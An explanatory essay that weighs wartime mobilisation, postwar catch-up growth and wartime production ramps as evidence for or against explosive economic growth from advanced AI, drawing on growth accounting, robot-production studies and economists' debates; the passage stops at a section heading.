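# Wartime mobilisation and catch-up growth as guides to AI-driven economic growth

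## The growth spurts and the terms for comparing them

A handful of national economies have grown several times faster than rich economies usually do, for periods of a few years to a few decades. The United States did so during the Second World War, West Germany and Japan after the war, South Korea from the early 1960s, and China after 1978. Economic historians have long studied these growth spurts, mostly to learn how countries get rich. More recently, people who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun to cite them, but they draw opposite conclusions from one another.

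Forecasters look to past growth spurts because of the gap between current growth and the growth some expect from advanced AI. Rich economies now grow by about 2 to 3% a year, and often by less. Output in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, rose 1.8% in 2024, according to *Lange Zeitreihen* (2025), a compilation of long statistical series by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. American output rose 2.1% in 2025, according to the official figures on DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* page. Some forecasters of advanced AI speak of 30% or more. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, asked whether world output could grow that fast before 2100 and judged it "plausible but far from certain". Growth of world output at 30% a year or more is called explosive growth, and would be roughly ten times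 the recent rate. The spurts averaged between 6 and 14% a year, depending on the country and the start and end dates chosen. Whether they are useful for forecasting an economy with advanced AI depends on what made them fast.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times, the number of years output takes to double if the rate holds. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation. Output doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% a year, about 8 years at 9%, and 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, these rates multiply output by 1.3, 2.4 and nearly 14.

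### Total output and output per person

All these rates refer to real gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the total value that producers in a country add in a year, meaning what they sell less the materials and services they bought from other firms. "Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of rising prices. GDP per person, or per capita, is GDP divided by population. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) uses it to measure incomes over the very long run.

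People who quote growth rates often don't say whether they mean total output or output per person. Explosive growth refers to total output, which also rises when the population grows. The familiar figure of about 2% a year since 1900 for the technological frontier (the countries with the highest technology and income) is a rate per person. The table therefore lists the two separately. The doubling times are for total output and are calculated from unrounded averages. The bottom row shows the United States in more ordinary years.

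| Economy and period | Length | Total output, average per year | Total output, fastest year | Doubling time | Per person, average per year | Per person, fastest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939–45 | 6 years | 11.3% | 18.9% (1942) | 6.5 years | 9.8% | 17.1% (1942) |
| West Germany, 1950–60 | 10 years | 8.2% | 12.0% (1955) | 8.8 years | 7.0% | 10.9% (1955) |
| West Germany, 1950–73 | 23 years | 6.0% | 12.0% (1955) | 11.9 years | 5.0% | 10.9% (1955) |
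| Japan, 1950–73 | 23 years | 9.0% | 13.1% (1960) | 8.1 years | 8.1% (from 1960) | 10.8% (1961) |
| South Korea, 1962–97 | 35 years | 9.2% | 15.0% (1973) | 7.8 years | 7.9% | 13.0% (1973) |
| China, 1978–2023 | 45 years | 8.9% | above 13.7% (1984) | 8.1 years | 8.0% | 13.7% (1984) |
| United States, 2000–19 | 19 years | 2.0% | 3.8% (2004) | 34.2 years | 1.2% | 2.9% (2004) |

The American wartime spurt had the highest average growth rate and was the shortest. In the official series, *Real Gross Domestic Product* from FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, output grew 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, though economic historians dispute how far wartime prices distort those rates. Growth then fell to about 8% in 1944, and output shrank by 11.6% in 1946. Average annual growth from 1939 was 14.0% if the period ends in 1944, but 11.3% if it ends in 1945.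 Despite the high average rate, output did not double during the spurt. It peaked in 1944 at 92% above its 1939 level and did not pass that peak until 1951.

West Germany's average growth rate varies just as much with the years chosen, though over a longer period. In the Bundesbank's figures, total output grew 8.2% a year in the 1950s and 4.3% a year from 1960 to 1973. Growth in the West German "miracle" was therefore about 8% a year if the term covers only the 1950s, or about 6% if it runs to 1973.

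Estimates of Japan's growth rate depend on the starting year. The 9.0% in the table comes from FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*, which draws on the Penn World Table, a standard academic dataset of national accounts. Kōsai (2008), in *The postwar Japanese economy, 1945–1973*, started in 1946 and got 9.6% by linking statistics that do not form one continuous series. The first decade of that growth was recovery from the disruption of defeat. *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*, a research note from the Japanese government's Economic and Social Research Institute, dates the high-growth era from the mid-1950s. Growth was often above 10% for about twenty years, then settled at around 5%, and fell to 1 to 3% after the crash of the early 1990s.

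Population growth accounts for 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points of each spurt's average yearly growth. South Korea's total output grew 9.2% a year in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, against 7.9% per person in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. Japan's output per person grew 8.1% a year from 1960, when the Bundesbank's series begins, to 1973, while total output grew 9.4%. The American per-person figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items* (2003), which counts soldiers stationed abroad in the population. Leaving them out would make wartime output per person look higher.

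China's figures are the least certain. The 8.9% is the statistics bureau's own average for 1979 to 2023, as reported by China's State Council, and it is roughly consistent with the World Bank's per-person series, in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. (The table's "above 13.7%" for 1984 also comes from that series. China's population was growing that year, so total output must have grown faster than output per person.) But FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*, taken from an earlier edition of the Penn World Table, shows total output growing only 7.0% a year from 1978 to 2011, while the World Bank's series shows output *per person* growing 8.8% a year over the same years. The two datasets contradict each other, because total output cannot grow more slowly than output per person while the population is rising. Over those 33 years, China's economy would have grown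 about ninefold at 7.0% a year and about sixteenfold at 8.8%.

None of this brings the spurts near 30% a year. South Korea's output rose 22-fold in 35 years, contracting only in 1980. At 30% a year, the same rise would take less than twelve years. Each spurt also happened in one country, while explosive growth refers to the whole world. World growth averaged about 3% while China grew at 8.9%. A single country can buy machines and methods from abroad and sell abroad what its own people cannot absorb, but the world as a whole has no outside partner to trade with.

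### Potential output and idle capacity

Output can rise because an economy becomes able to produce more, or because it uses more of what it already has. Economists distinguish the two using potential output, which is what an economy can produce with its workers and plant normally employed. In a slump, actual output falls below potential, and some workers and factories are idle. Putting this idle capacity back to use can raise output without new technology or investment.

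Growth of this kind can be very fast, but it stops when the slack runs out. If an economy that could produce 100 is producing 80 and closes the gap in two years, its output rises by a quarter, or almost 12% a year, which would look like a miracle in the table above. In the third year, growth falls back to the growth rate of potential output.

The United States clearly had some slack before the war. Its output fell 26% between 1929 and 1933, and in 1939 it was only 10% above its 1929 level, although the population had grown and technology had improved. It is harder to say how much slack remained when the war orders arrived. Because potential output is defined as what an economy can normally produce, a country at war can exceed it for a while by running its plants round the clock and drawing in people who would otherwise be at school, at home or retired. Few people would accept that pace in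 peacetime.

### Growth accounting

To see where a spurt came from, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into a part due to more labour, a part due to more capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and a remainder. The formula is:

output growth = TFP growth + capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital as profit, rent and interest. The labour share is the rest, which goes to workers.

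Income shares serve as the weights because, in competitive markets, the owner of a machine earns about what the machine adds to output. If capital earns 30% of national income, then 1% more capital of every kind adds about 0.3% to output, and by the same reasoning 1% more labour adds about 0.7%. In symbols, output is *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is TFP, and the weights apply to small proportional changes in *K* and *L*. The assumption of competitive markets fits a war economy poorly, because governments fix prices, allocate steel and own many of the factories.

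In a made-up example, an economy grows 9% in a year while its capital stock grows 12% and its hours of work 2%, and the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. Capital contributes 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points and labour contributes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. Together they account for 5 of the 9 points, so TFP growth is 4%. If the population also grew 2%, output per person grew about 7%, with 4 points from TFP and 3 from extra capital per worker (0.3 times the 10 points by which capital outgrew the workforce).

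In a second case, the same economy is recovering from a slump. Output again grows 9%, and hours of work grow 6% as firms rehire. The capital stock does not grow, because firms only switch on machines they already own. Labour contributes 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points and capital contributes nothing, so TFP growth is 4.8%. That is higher than in the first case, although nobody has invented or installed anything. Statisticians usually measure all the capital a country owns, whether or not it is running, so restarting an idle factory raises measured TFP and looks like technical progress.

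So TFP covers more than technology. Better machines and methods raise it, but so do moves of workers from small farms into factories, and so do errors in the data. The accounts also don't show why capital grew. If a firm builds a new plant because a new process has made it profitable, the plant counts as capital growth even though the process was the cause. Still, the accounts separate cases that the table groups together. A spurt that came mostly from putting idle plant back to use gives a forecaster different reasons to expect another than one that came from heavy investment or new methods.

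### Reference classes

A common way to forecast something unfamiliar is to look at how similar past cases turned out. These cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the base rate. For example, a builder estimating how long a kitchen will take can look at the last twenty kitchens. The hard part is deciding which cases count as similar, because any event has many features and matching on different features gives different reference classes.

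The American war economy belongs to several such sets. It was a wartime mobilisation, and in most of those, civilians consume less so that armies can have more. It was also a recovery from a depression, and a burst of growth in a country already at the technological frontier, unlike Japan, South Korea or China, which could adopt methods that richer countries already used. A forecaster who treats it as a recovery will expect such growth to end once idle workers and factories are back in use, while one who treats it as growth at the frontier will find it remarkable that it happened at all.

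A reference class can also be very broad. In *Ockham's Razor and Economic Growth*, Ovaska and Sumell searched the per-person growth records of 195 countries from 1800 to 2022 and found that growth above 8% a year has never lasted longer than 50 years. This is a useful base rate for a fast-growing poor country. What it implies for AI is less clear, because the researchers chose the cases by growth rate, and the question about AI is whether the causes of growth would be the same.

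Davidson's study faces the same problem with data that don't come from wars or growth miracles. Extrapolating the last 150 years of output per person at the frontier keeps growth near 2% a year until 2100. A naive extrapolation of the last 10,000 years of total world output reaches 30% a year within decades, because growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%. Before bringing in any theory, Davidson gave weight to both series, with more on the recent one for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates. Choosing the right reference class takes more than the data, because it requires an account of why growth was steady in one period and accelerating in the other.

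Forecasters disagree about the spurts in the same way. Some take them as proof that whole economies can grow at rates that once seemed absurd, and so see them as a reason not to dismiss another large jump. Others hold that the spurts drew on idle capacity or on methods borrowed from richer countries, and expect AI to affect growth about as much as electricity or computing did. Still others think none of the spurts is much of a guide in either direction, because population limited the number of workers each time, and machines that could do all human work would remove that limit.

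## The view that past spurts show very fast growth is possible

Many people dismiss growth of 20 or 30% a year before hearing any argument about AI, because it is so far outside the experience of rich countries. Those who think this is too quick often point to past growth spurts. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2023, covers both this argument and the main reply to it. Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, gave explosive growth a 65% chance if AI comes to do the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, gave it 10 to 20%.

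They meant something a little weaker than 30% a year. Besiroglu's definition was growth of at least ten times the past century's yearly rate for at least a decade, which in practice meant about 20% a year. At that rate, output doubles every 3.8 years and rises about sixfold in ten years.

### East Asia and the starting odds

Besiroglu argued that the growth rate has jumped before, since farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies grew much faster than farming ones. He also pointed to East Asia, where several countries grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. This, he said, "helps rule out very low priors for growth accelerations".

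A prior is the probability someone gives to an outcome before weighing the specific evidence for it. Suppose the case for AI-driven growth is good enough to multiply the odds by 20. Someone who started at 0.1% ends up at about 2% and can still ignore the possibility, while someone who started at 5% ends up at about 51%. A modest change in the prior can therefore decide whether the rest of the argument matters. Besiroglu wanted history to justify only that change, so that people would judge the arguments about AI on their merits.

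The East Asian record supports this view, though less strongly than "double-digit growth" suggests. South Korea grew faster than 10% only in its better years, and its long-run average of 9.2% was less than half of Besiroglu's threshold. He also listed China among the cases of the 1960s and 1970s, but its long spurt began in 1978. All of these cases were single countries, whereas he was forecasting world output.

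Clancy agreed that growth had accelerated before and had, in rare cases, come "within sight" of the rates under discussion, and that this was a good reason to give another acceleration some chance. But he objected that nobody attributes the earlier cases to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy, so they are weak evidence of what AI would do. His estimate of 10 to 20% therefore already took these precedents into account. The two men's estimates still differed because they disagreed about how many tasks would resist automation and for how long, which the growth records of South Korea and Japan could not settle.

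### Converting car plants

Forecasters also look to war production, because national growth rates don't show how fast factories could build the machines that would do the work. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd imagined humanoid robots that could take over many physical jobs and estimated how soon they could make up a large part of the workforce.

Todd expected demand for humanoid robots to be very high, perhaps a billion a year, because he estimated that they would eventually cost under $1 an hour. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote, in early 2025. Manufacturing costs often fall by something like 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would bring the cost down to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance, electricity and computing make up the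 rest of his estimate.

On the supply side, Todd pointed out that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The world now makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. If car plants could produce half that weight in robots weighing about 80 kg each, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounded this to a billion and thought the switch might take less than five years. He expected reaching a billion to take much longer without the car plants, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 years even if production doubles every year.

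The weak point in Todd's estimate is its use of weight to measure what a factory can do. One reader objected that factories depend on several layers of suppliers, and that a humanoid robot has more in common with a surgical robot or a chip-making chamber than with a car. This reader expected the step from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asked whether one should just extrapolate once production of good robots was doubling every year. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable then, but thought that reliability and repair would still hold robots back. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

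Tesla tried a conversion of this kind in 2026, when it stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid robot there. According to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社), workers stripped out the car line and installed new equipment in about four months, including lines from Germany and dozens of smaller ones for actuators and batteries. That is quick, but Tesla seems to have reused the building more than the machines.

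Output has been slower to arrive. By September Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, but the hands were breaking and suppliers could not keep up (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the line would need at least another year to reach its planned rate of about 20,000 a week. The hands and custom gears were still causing trouble (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Even so, if "several hundred" means about 500, Tesla plans a fortyfold rise in little more than a year.

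### Six demand shocks

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at how fast production grew after sudden jumps in demand. They assumed that robots become able to do most manual work, that money is plentiful, and that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. They collected six cases in which war forced manufacturers to produce far more of a complicated product. The last column of the table below divides the yearly multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

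| Product | Yearly output multiplier before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
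| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

American fighter output was growing 25% a year before a demand shock and nearly tripled each year after it. Denain and Rivière concluded from the cases they considered most comparable that such a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2.

The study applied this range, 1.4 to 2.2, to current robot production. Output of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mainly for inspection and security, has been doubling every 10 months, which multiplies output by about 2.3 each year. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.4 gives yearly growth of 3.2 times, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1 times, so output would double every 7 months at the slow end and every 5 months at the fast end. Drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms are growing much more slowly today, and the study gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for them.

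Humanoid output has been doubling even faster, about every six months, and reached roughly 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière distrusted that trend because the numbers were small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Growth has held up fairly well since. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 shipments for the year, about three times the 2025 figure. Makers had shipped over 38,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

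The range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers four of the six cases, leaving out the lowest, drones at 1.2, and the highest, rubber at 4.7. One reason to exclude rubber is that the industry started from almost nothing, which makes a large multiple easier to reach, but humanoids start from almost nothing too. The drone figure is also odd because the study describes output climbing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which sounds like a much bigger acceleration than 1.2.

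Because growth compounds, leaving out these two cases changes the projection a great deal. Denain and Rivière imagined a shock at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 500,000 quadrupeds a year, and projected 15 to 60 million a year three years later. Including the drone and rubber figures widens the range to between about 10 million and about 600 million. The cases also have a selection problem, because the researchers looked for shocks that had led to rapid increases in production and so would have left out any attempt that stalled.

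Even synthetic rubber, the fastest case, grew much more slowly than Todd's five-year conversion would require. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year. At synthetic rubber's growth rate, output would reach about 22 million robots a year after five years.

### Factories and gears

Past multipliers can't show which inputs would run out first, so Denain and Rivière also counted factories and parts. A new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a Western car plant takes 6 to 10 months. They estimated output per square foot from RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory run by the American company Agility Robotics. If it reaches 60% of its output target, it will make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars. Making ten million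 humanoids a year would then take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

These numbers suggest that building enough factories for ten million robots is manageable, but they also cast doubt on Todd's figure of a billion. At RoboFab's output per square metre, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million humanoids. Todd's calculation by weight implies nine robots for every car, or about ten times that number. One early factory is weak evidence, and later ones may produce more in the same space, but the tenfold gap would still need explaining.

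Denain and Rivière found the tightest limit in reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries the load in the thighs, and each humanoid in their parts list uses six. That caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of these reducers go into humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same cap. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

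Reducers, the gears in robot joints, are easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière thought a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The number of humanoids would be lower if they were more dexterous, because every finger joint needs its own gears. Tesla's current hand has about 50 actuators.

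With these limits included, the forecasts were lower than those from the demand shocks alone. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030, again with a shock at the end of 2027.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | From the demand shocks alone | Achievable | Plausible | Near or past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
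| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

For humanoids and quadrupeds, the war record was the more optimistic guide. Part of the gap arises because companies would spend most of the first year building capacity, leaving about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030 instead of three.

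The forecasts also depend on a shock that hasn't happened. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection, by Counterpoint Research's count. In Chinese factories, humanoids are about half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière called achievable after a shock.

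### One product and a whole economy

All these multipliers describe single products, and an economy can multiply its output of one product while growing much more slowly overall. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, but total output rose by only 18.9% in the best year of the war. A product adds to GDP growth roughly in proportion to its share of GDP. If tanks are 1% of output and tank production triples, this adds 2 percentage points to GDP growth, provided that other output stays the same. In a war, other output is affected because tank production takes workers and steel from it.

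Robots would add to GDP more through the work they do than through their value as products. Ten million humanoids at $10,000 each cost $100 billion, about a tenth of 1% of world output. If each one does manual work as well as a person and, by running day and night, replaces four workers, together they add the equivalent of 40 million workers, about 1% of a world workforce of some 3.6 billion. By growth accounting, with a labour share of 0.7, this adds about 0.8 points of growth in a year. That is a large addition to the usual 3%, but far short of 30%.

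Under the same assumptions, making a billion robots a year would more than double the effective workforce within a year, and world growth could pass 30%. The case for explosive growth from war production therefore depends heavily on whether factories could reach Todd's number or only Denain and Rivière's, and also on how long the expansion lasts. If robot output tripled in each of the two years after reaching ten million, its contribution to growth would rise from 0.8 to about 7 percentage points a year.

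There are good arguments for the faster figure. Denain and Rivière noted that wartime governments could redirect whole industries by order, which peacetime firms cannot do, but they also thought demand for robots able to replace manual labour could be far larger than any demand in their table. A machine that does an hour's work for under a dollar would give firms a strong reason to rebuild their plants without a government order. Todd added that advanced AI would help manage the construction, and guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past.

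Unlike wartime planes and tanks, robots could also help build more of themselves. Denain and Rivière left this out of their forecasts because they expected it to matter only after the first waves of production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes it and estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. Replies of this kind may well be right, but they depend on what AI and robots will be able to do. The war record supports them only by showing that factories can change over quickly when somebody badly wants the product.

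## The view that past spurts were one-off and AI will resemble earlier technologies

Economists who expect modest growth from AI accept that South Korea grew by 9% a year and that American car plants quickly switched to making tanks, but they think these are the wrong cases to learn from. In their view, the growth came mostly from putting idle plants back to work or copying methods from richer countries, whereas AI would have to raise output in countries that have no richer ones to copy. Income per person in those countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived.

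These economists instead compare AI with electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that such technologies also keep improving for many years and prompt other inventions. They think AI fits the description.

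### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Matt Clancy cited this record in his debate with Besiroglu. Electricity, the chemical industry and computers each remade the material world, he said, yet anyone looking for them on a chart of American growth would be "hard pressed to see much of anything". The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar remark in 2022, in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, about the fifty years after 1870, which left people in a different world even though the growth figures look mediocre. He suspected that the figures were missing something. If so, AI could change daily life enormously while measured growth stays in single digits.

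Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's study of explosive growth, disputed its argument that an earlier tenfold rise in growth, from 0.3% to 3%, gave some precedent for another tenfold rise to 30%. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he answered that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History does show that growth once rose by about three percentage points. Jones also pointed out that 30% growth in income per person for 25 years would make people roughly 1,000 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times above starvation level.

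Davidson conceded that the ratio was shaky and that he should rely on it less, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly rule out 3% growth. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

### Why the gains come late

American factories began to adopt electric power in the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam around 1920 but did not fully replace it until the 1940s, according to an essay published by the think tank AEI. The economic historian Paul David, whom Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the US Senate, called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". At first, owners mostly swapped the steam engine for one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor,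 which let them arrange the plant in the order of the work. To do this, firms needed new buildings and people who knew how to run them.

Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom came between 1995 and 2004, when American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice the rate of the 2010s (Syverson 2026). Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leaves output per hour about 14% higher. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow by that much in six months.

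Syverson estimates that a general-purpose technology usually adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Some inventions raise growth for less time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. Output per hour stayed higher afterwards, but the light bulb no longer made it grow faster.

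Part of the delay comes from how productivity is measured, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output, and it takes five of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 with the same workforce, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five have made something valuable. If they had built an office block, statisticians would have counted it as investment. Later, the new way of working lets the 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity rises 16% from its low point, which overstates the improvement because nobody counted the redesign as an input. Syverson and two co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

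The gains also stay modest because, as a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy can shrink. Benjamin Jones noted that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Such productivity made corn very cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Computing has also become cheap, with power per dollar improving by more than 30% a year. People then spend more of their money on things that have hardly improved, such as crossing town or mending a broken leg, and these come to dominate average growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it means that a sector can grow explosively without the economy doing so.

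### Acemoglu's task arithmetic

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, quantified the view that AI will have a modest effect on growth. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when a small improvement makes one part of the economy cheaper to run, total productivity rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the proportional saving. If haircuts are 1% of GDP and become 10% cheaper to provide, total productivity rises by 0.1%.

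Acemoglu needed four inputs to apply the formula to AI. The table compares them with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024. The values come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating | 23% | 50% |
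| Average cost saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6%, the share of GDP in tasks that firms would actually hand to AI within ten years. The 27% saving applies to labour costs, which are 53.5% of the total, so these tasks become about 14.4% cheaper overall. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise in TFP over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year.

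In June 2026, Acemoglu was still estimating that AI would raise TFP by about 0.55%, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. He lowered the figure to allow for smaller savings on hard tasks, since most experiments have tested AI on easy ones. He expected GDP to rise more than TFP, by 1 to 1.5%.

The tenfold gap between the two columns comes from multiplying several moderate differences in inputs, and Acemoglu's inputs are old. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. The 27% is the average of two experiments with early language models, which saved 14% in customer service and 40% in writing. Models have improved since then. In November 2026, METR reported that they could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Acemoglu's inputs for tasks affected and for savings both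 look too low now. Even so, Aghion and Bunel's much larger inputs imply that AI would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year, less than computers added in the 1990s.

### Clancy's bottlenecks

Acemoglu's estimate is for the next ten years, with AI roughly as people knew it in 2024. Clancy considered much stronger AI that could in principle do most or all human tasks, and still thought explosive growth unlikely. He explained why with a simple model from work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

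In the model, inventing enough to deliver 2% growth requires completing every task on a long list. If machines finish half the list instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, unless the people freed from the automated half move over to help. If they do, the remaining tasks have twice the workforce and invention goes twice as fast. But if each year machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks and every task needs 1% more hours because new ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when automation never stopped but growth didn't accelerate.

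The model also gives very fast growth if automation speeds up. Besiroglu thought computing power would be enough to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of being enough for the first 20%. The share left to people would fall from 80% to 10%, so each remaining task would have eight times the workforce. If this took 20 to 30 years, and tasks kept getting harder by 1% a year, growth would rise from 2% to about 12 or 13%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the pace of automation, and the long record of steady growth is good evidence only if that pace stays close to its past rate.

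Clancy thought AI would resemble earlier technologies because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to run its course. Some jobs have never produced data that a machine could learn from. Doctors and lawyers need licences, and people will pay to hear a live musician even when a recording is nearly free. Some work, such as rival advertising, could use any amount of intelligence without making anybody richer. He thought no single bottleneck could stop explosive growth, but expected their effects to add up.

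Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments at once, and that the money at stake would push governments to loosen rules. Clancy found these replies speculative and does not seem to have published a revised estimate since 2023.

### Countries that did grow by 30%

Some economies have grown faster than 30% a year. Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, averaged 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the IMF (2025), so its output more than tripled in three years. Foreign oil companies began pumping crude off its coast at the end of 2019. Oil production rose 58% between 2023 and 2024, from 142 million barrels to 225 million, and the oil sector's real output rose by the same percentage. The rest of the economy grew 13%, partly because the government spent its new oil income on construction. Growth slowed to 19.3% in 2025, and the IMF projects 16.2% for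 2026, according to *Guyana set to remain Caribbean’s fastest-growing economy* (Guyana Department of Public Information, 2026).

Guyana could grow so fast because it is tiny. The drilling ships, engineers and money came from a world economy more than 4,000 times its size. Its oil is less than 1% of world production, so it can sell every barrel without pushing the price down much. If every country found as much oil for its size in the same few years, there would not be enough rigs to drill it or enough buyers near the old price. Guyana's example does give narrow support to the case for fast growth, because it shows that output can rise by 40% a year with little extra local labour when somebody installs enough productive equipment.

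The other extreme figures come from recoveries. According to the World Bank, Rwanda's output fell by about half in 1994, the year of the genocide, and grew by about 35% in 1995. The economy was still about a third smaller than in 1993. Survivors and returning refugees went back to existing land and buildings, whereas an AI boom would have no earlier level of output to return to.

### If AI does more than some of the tasks

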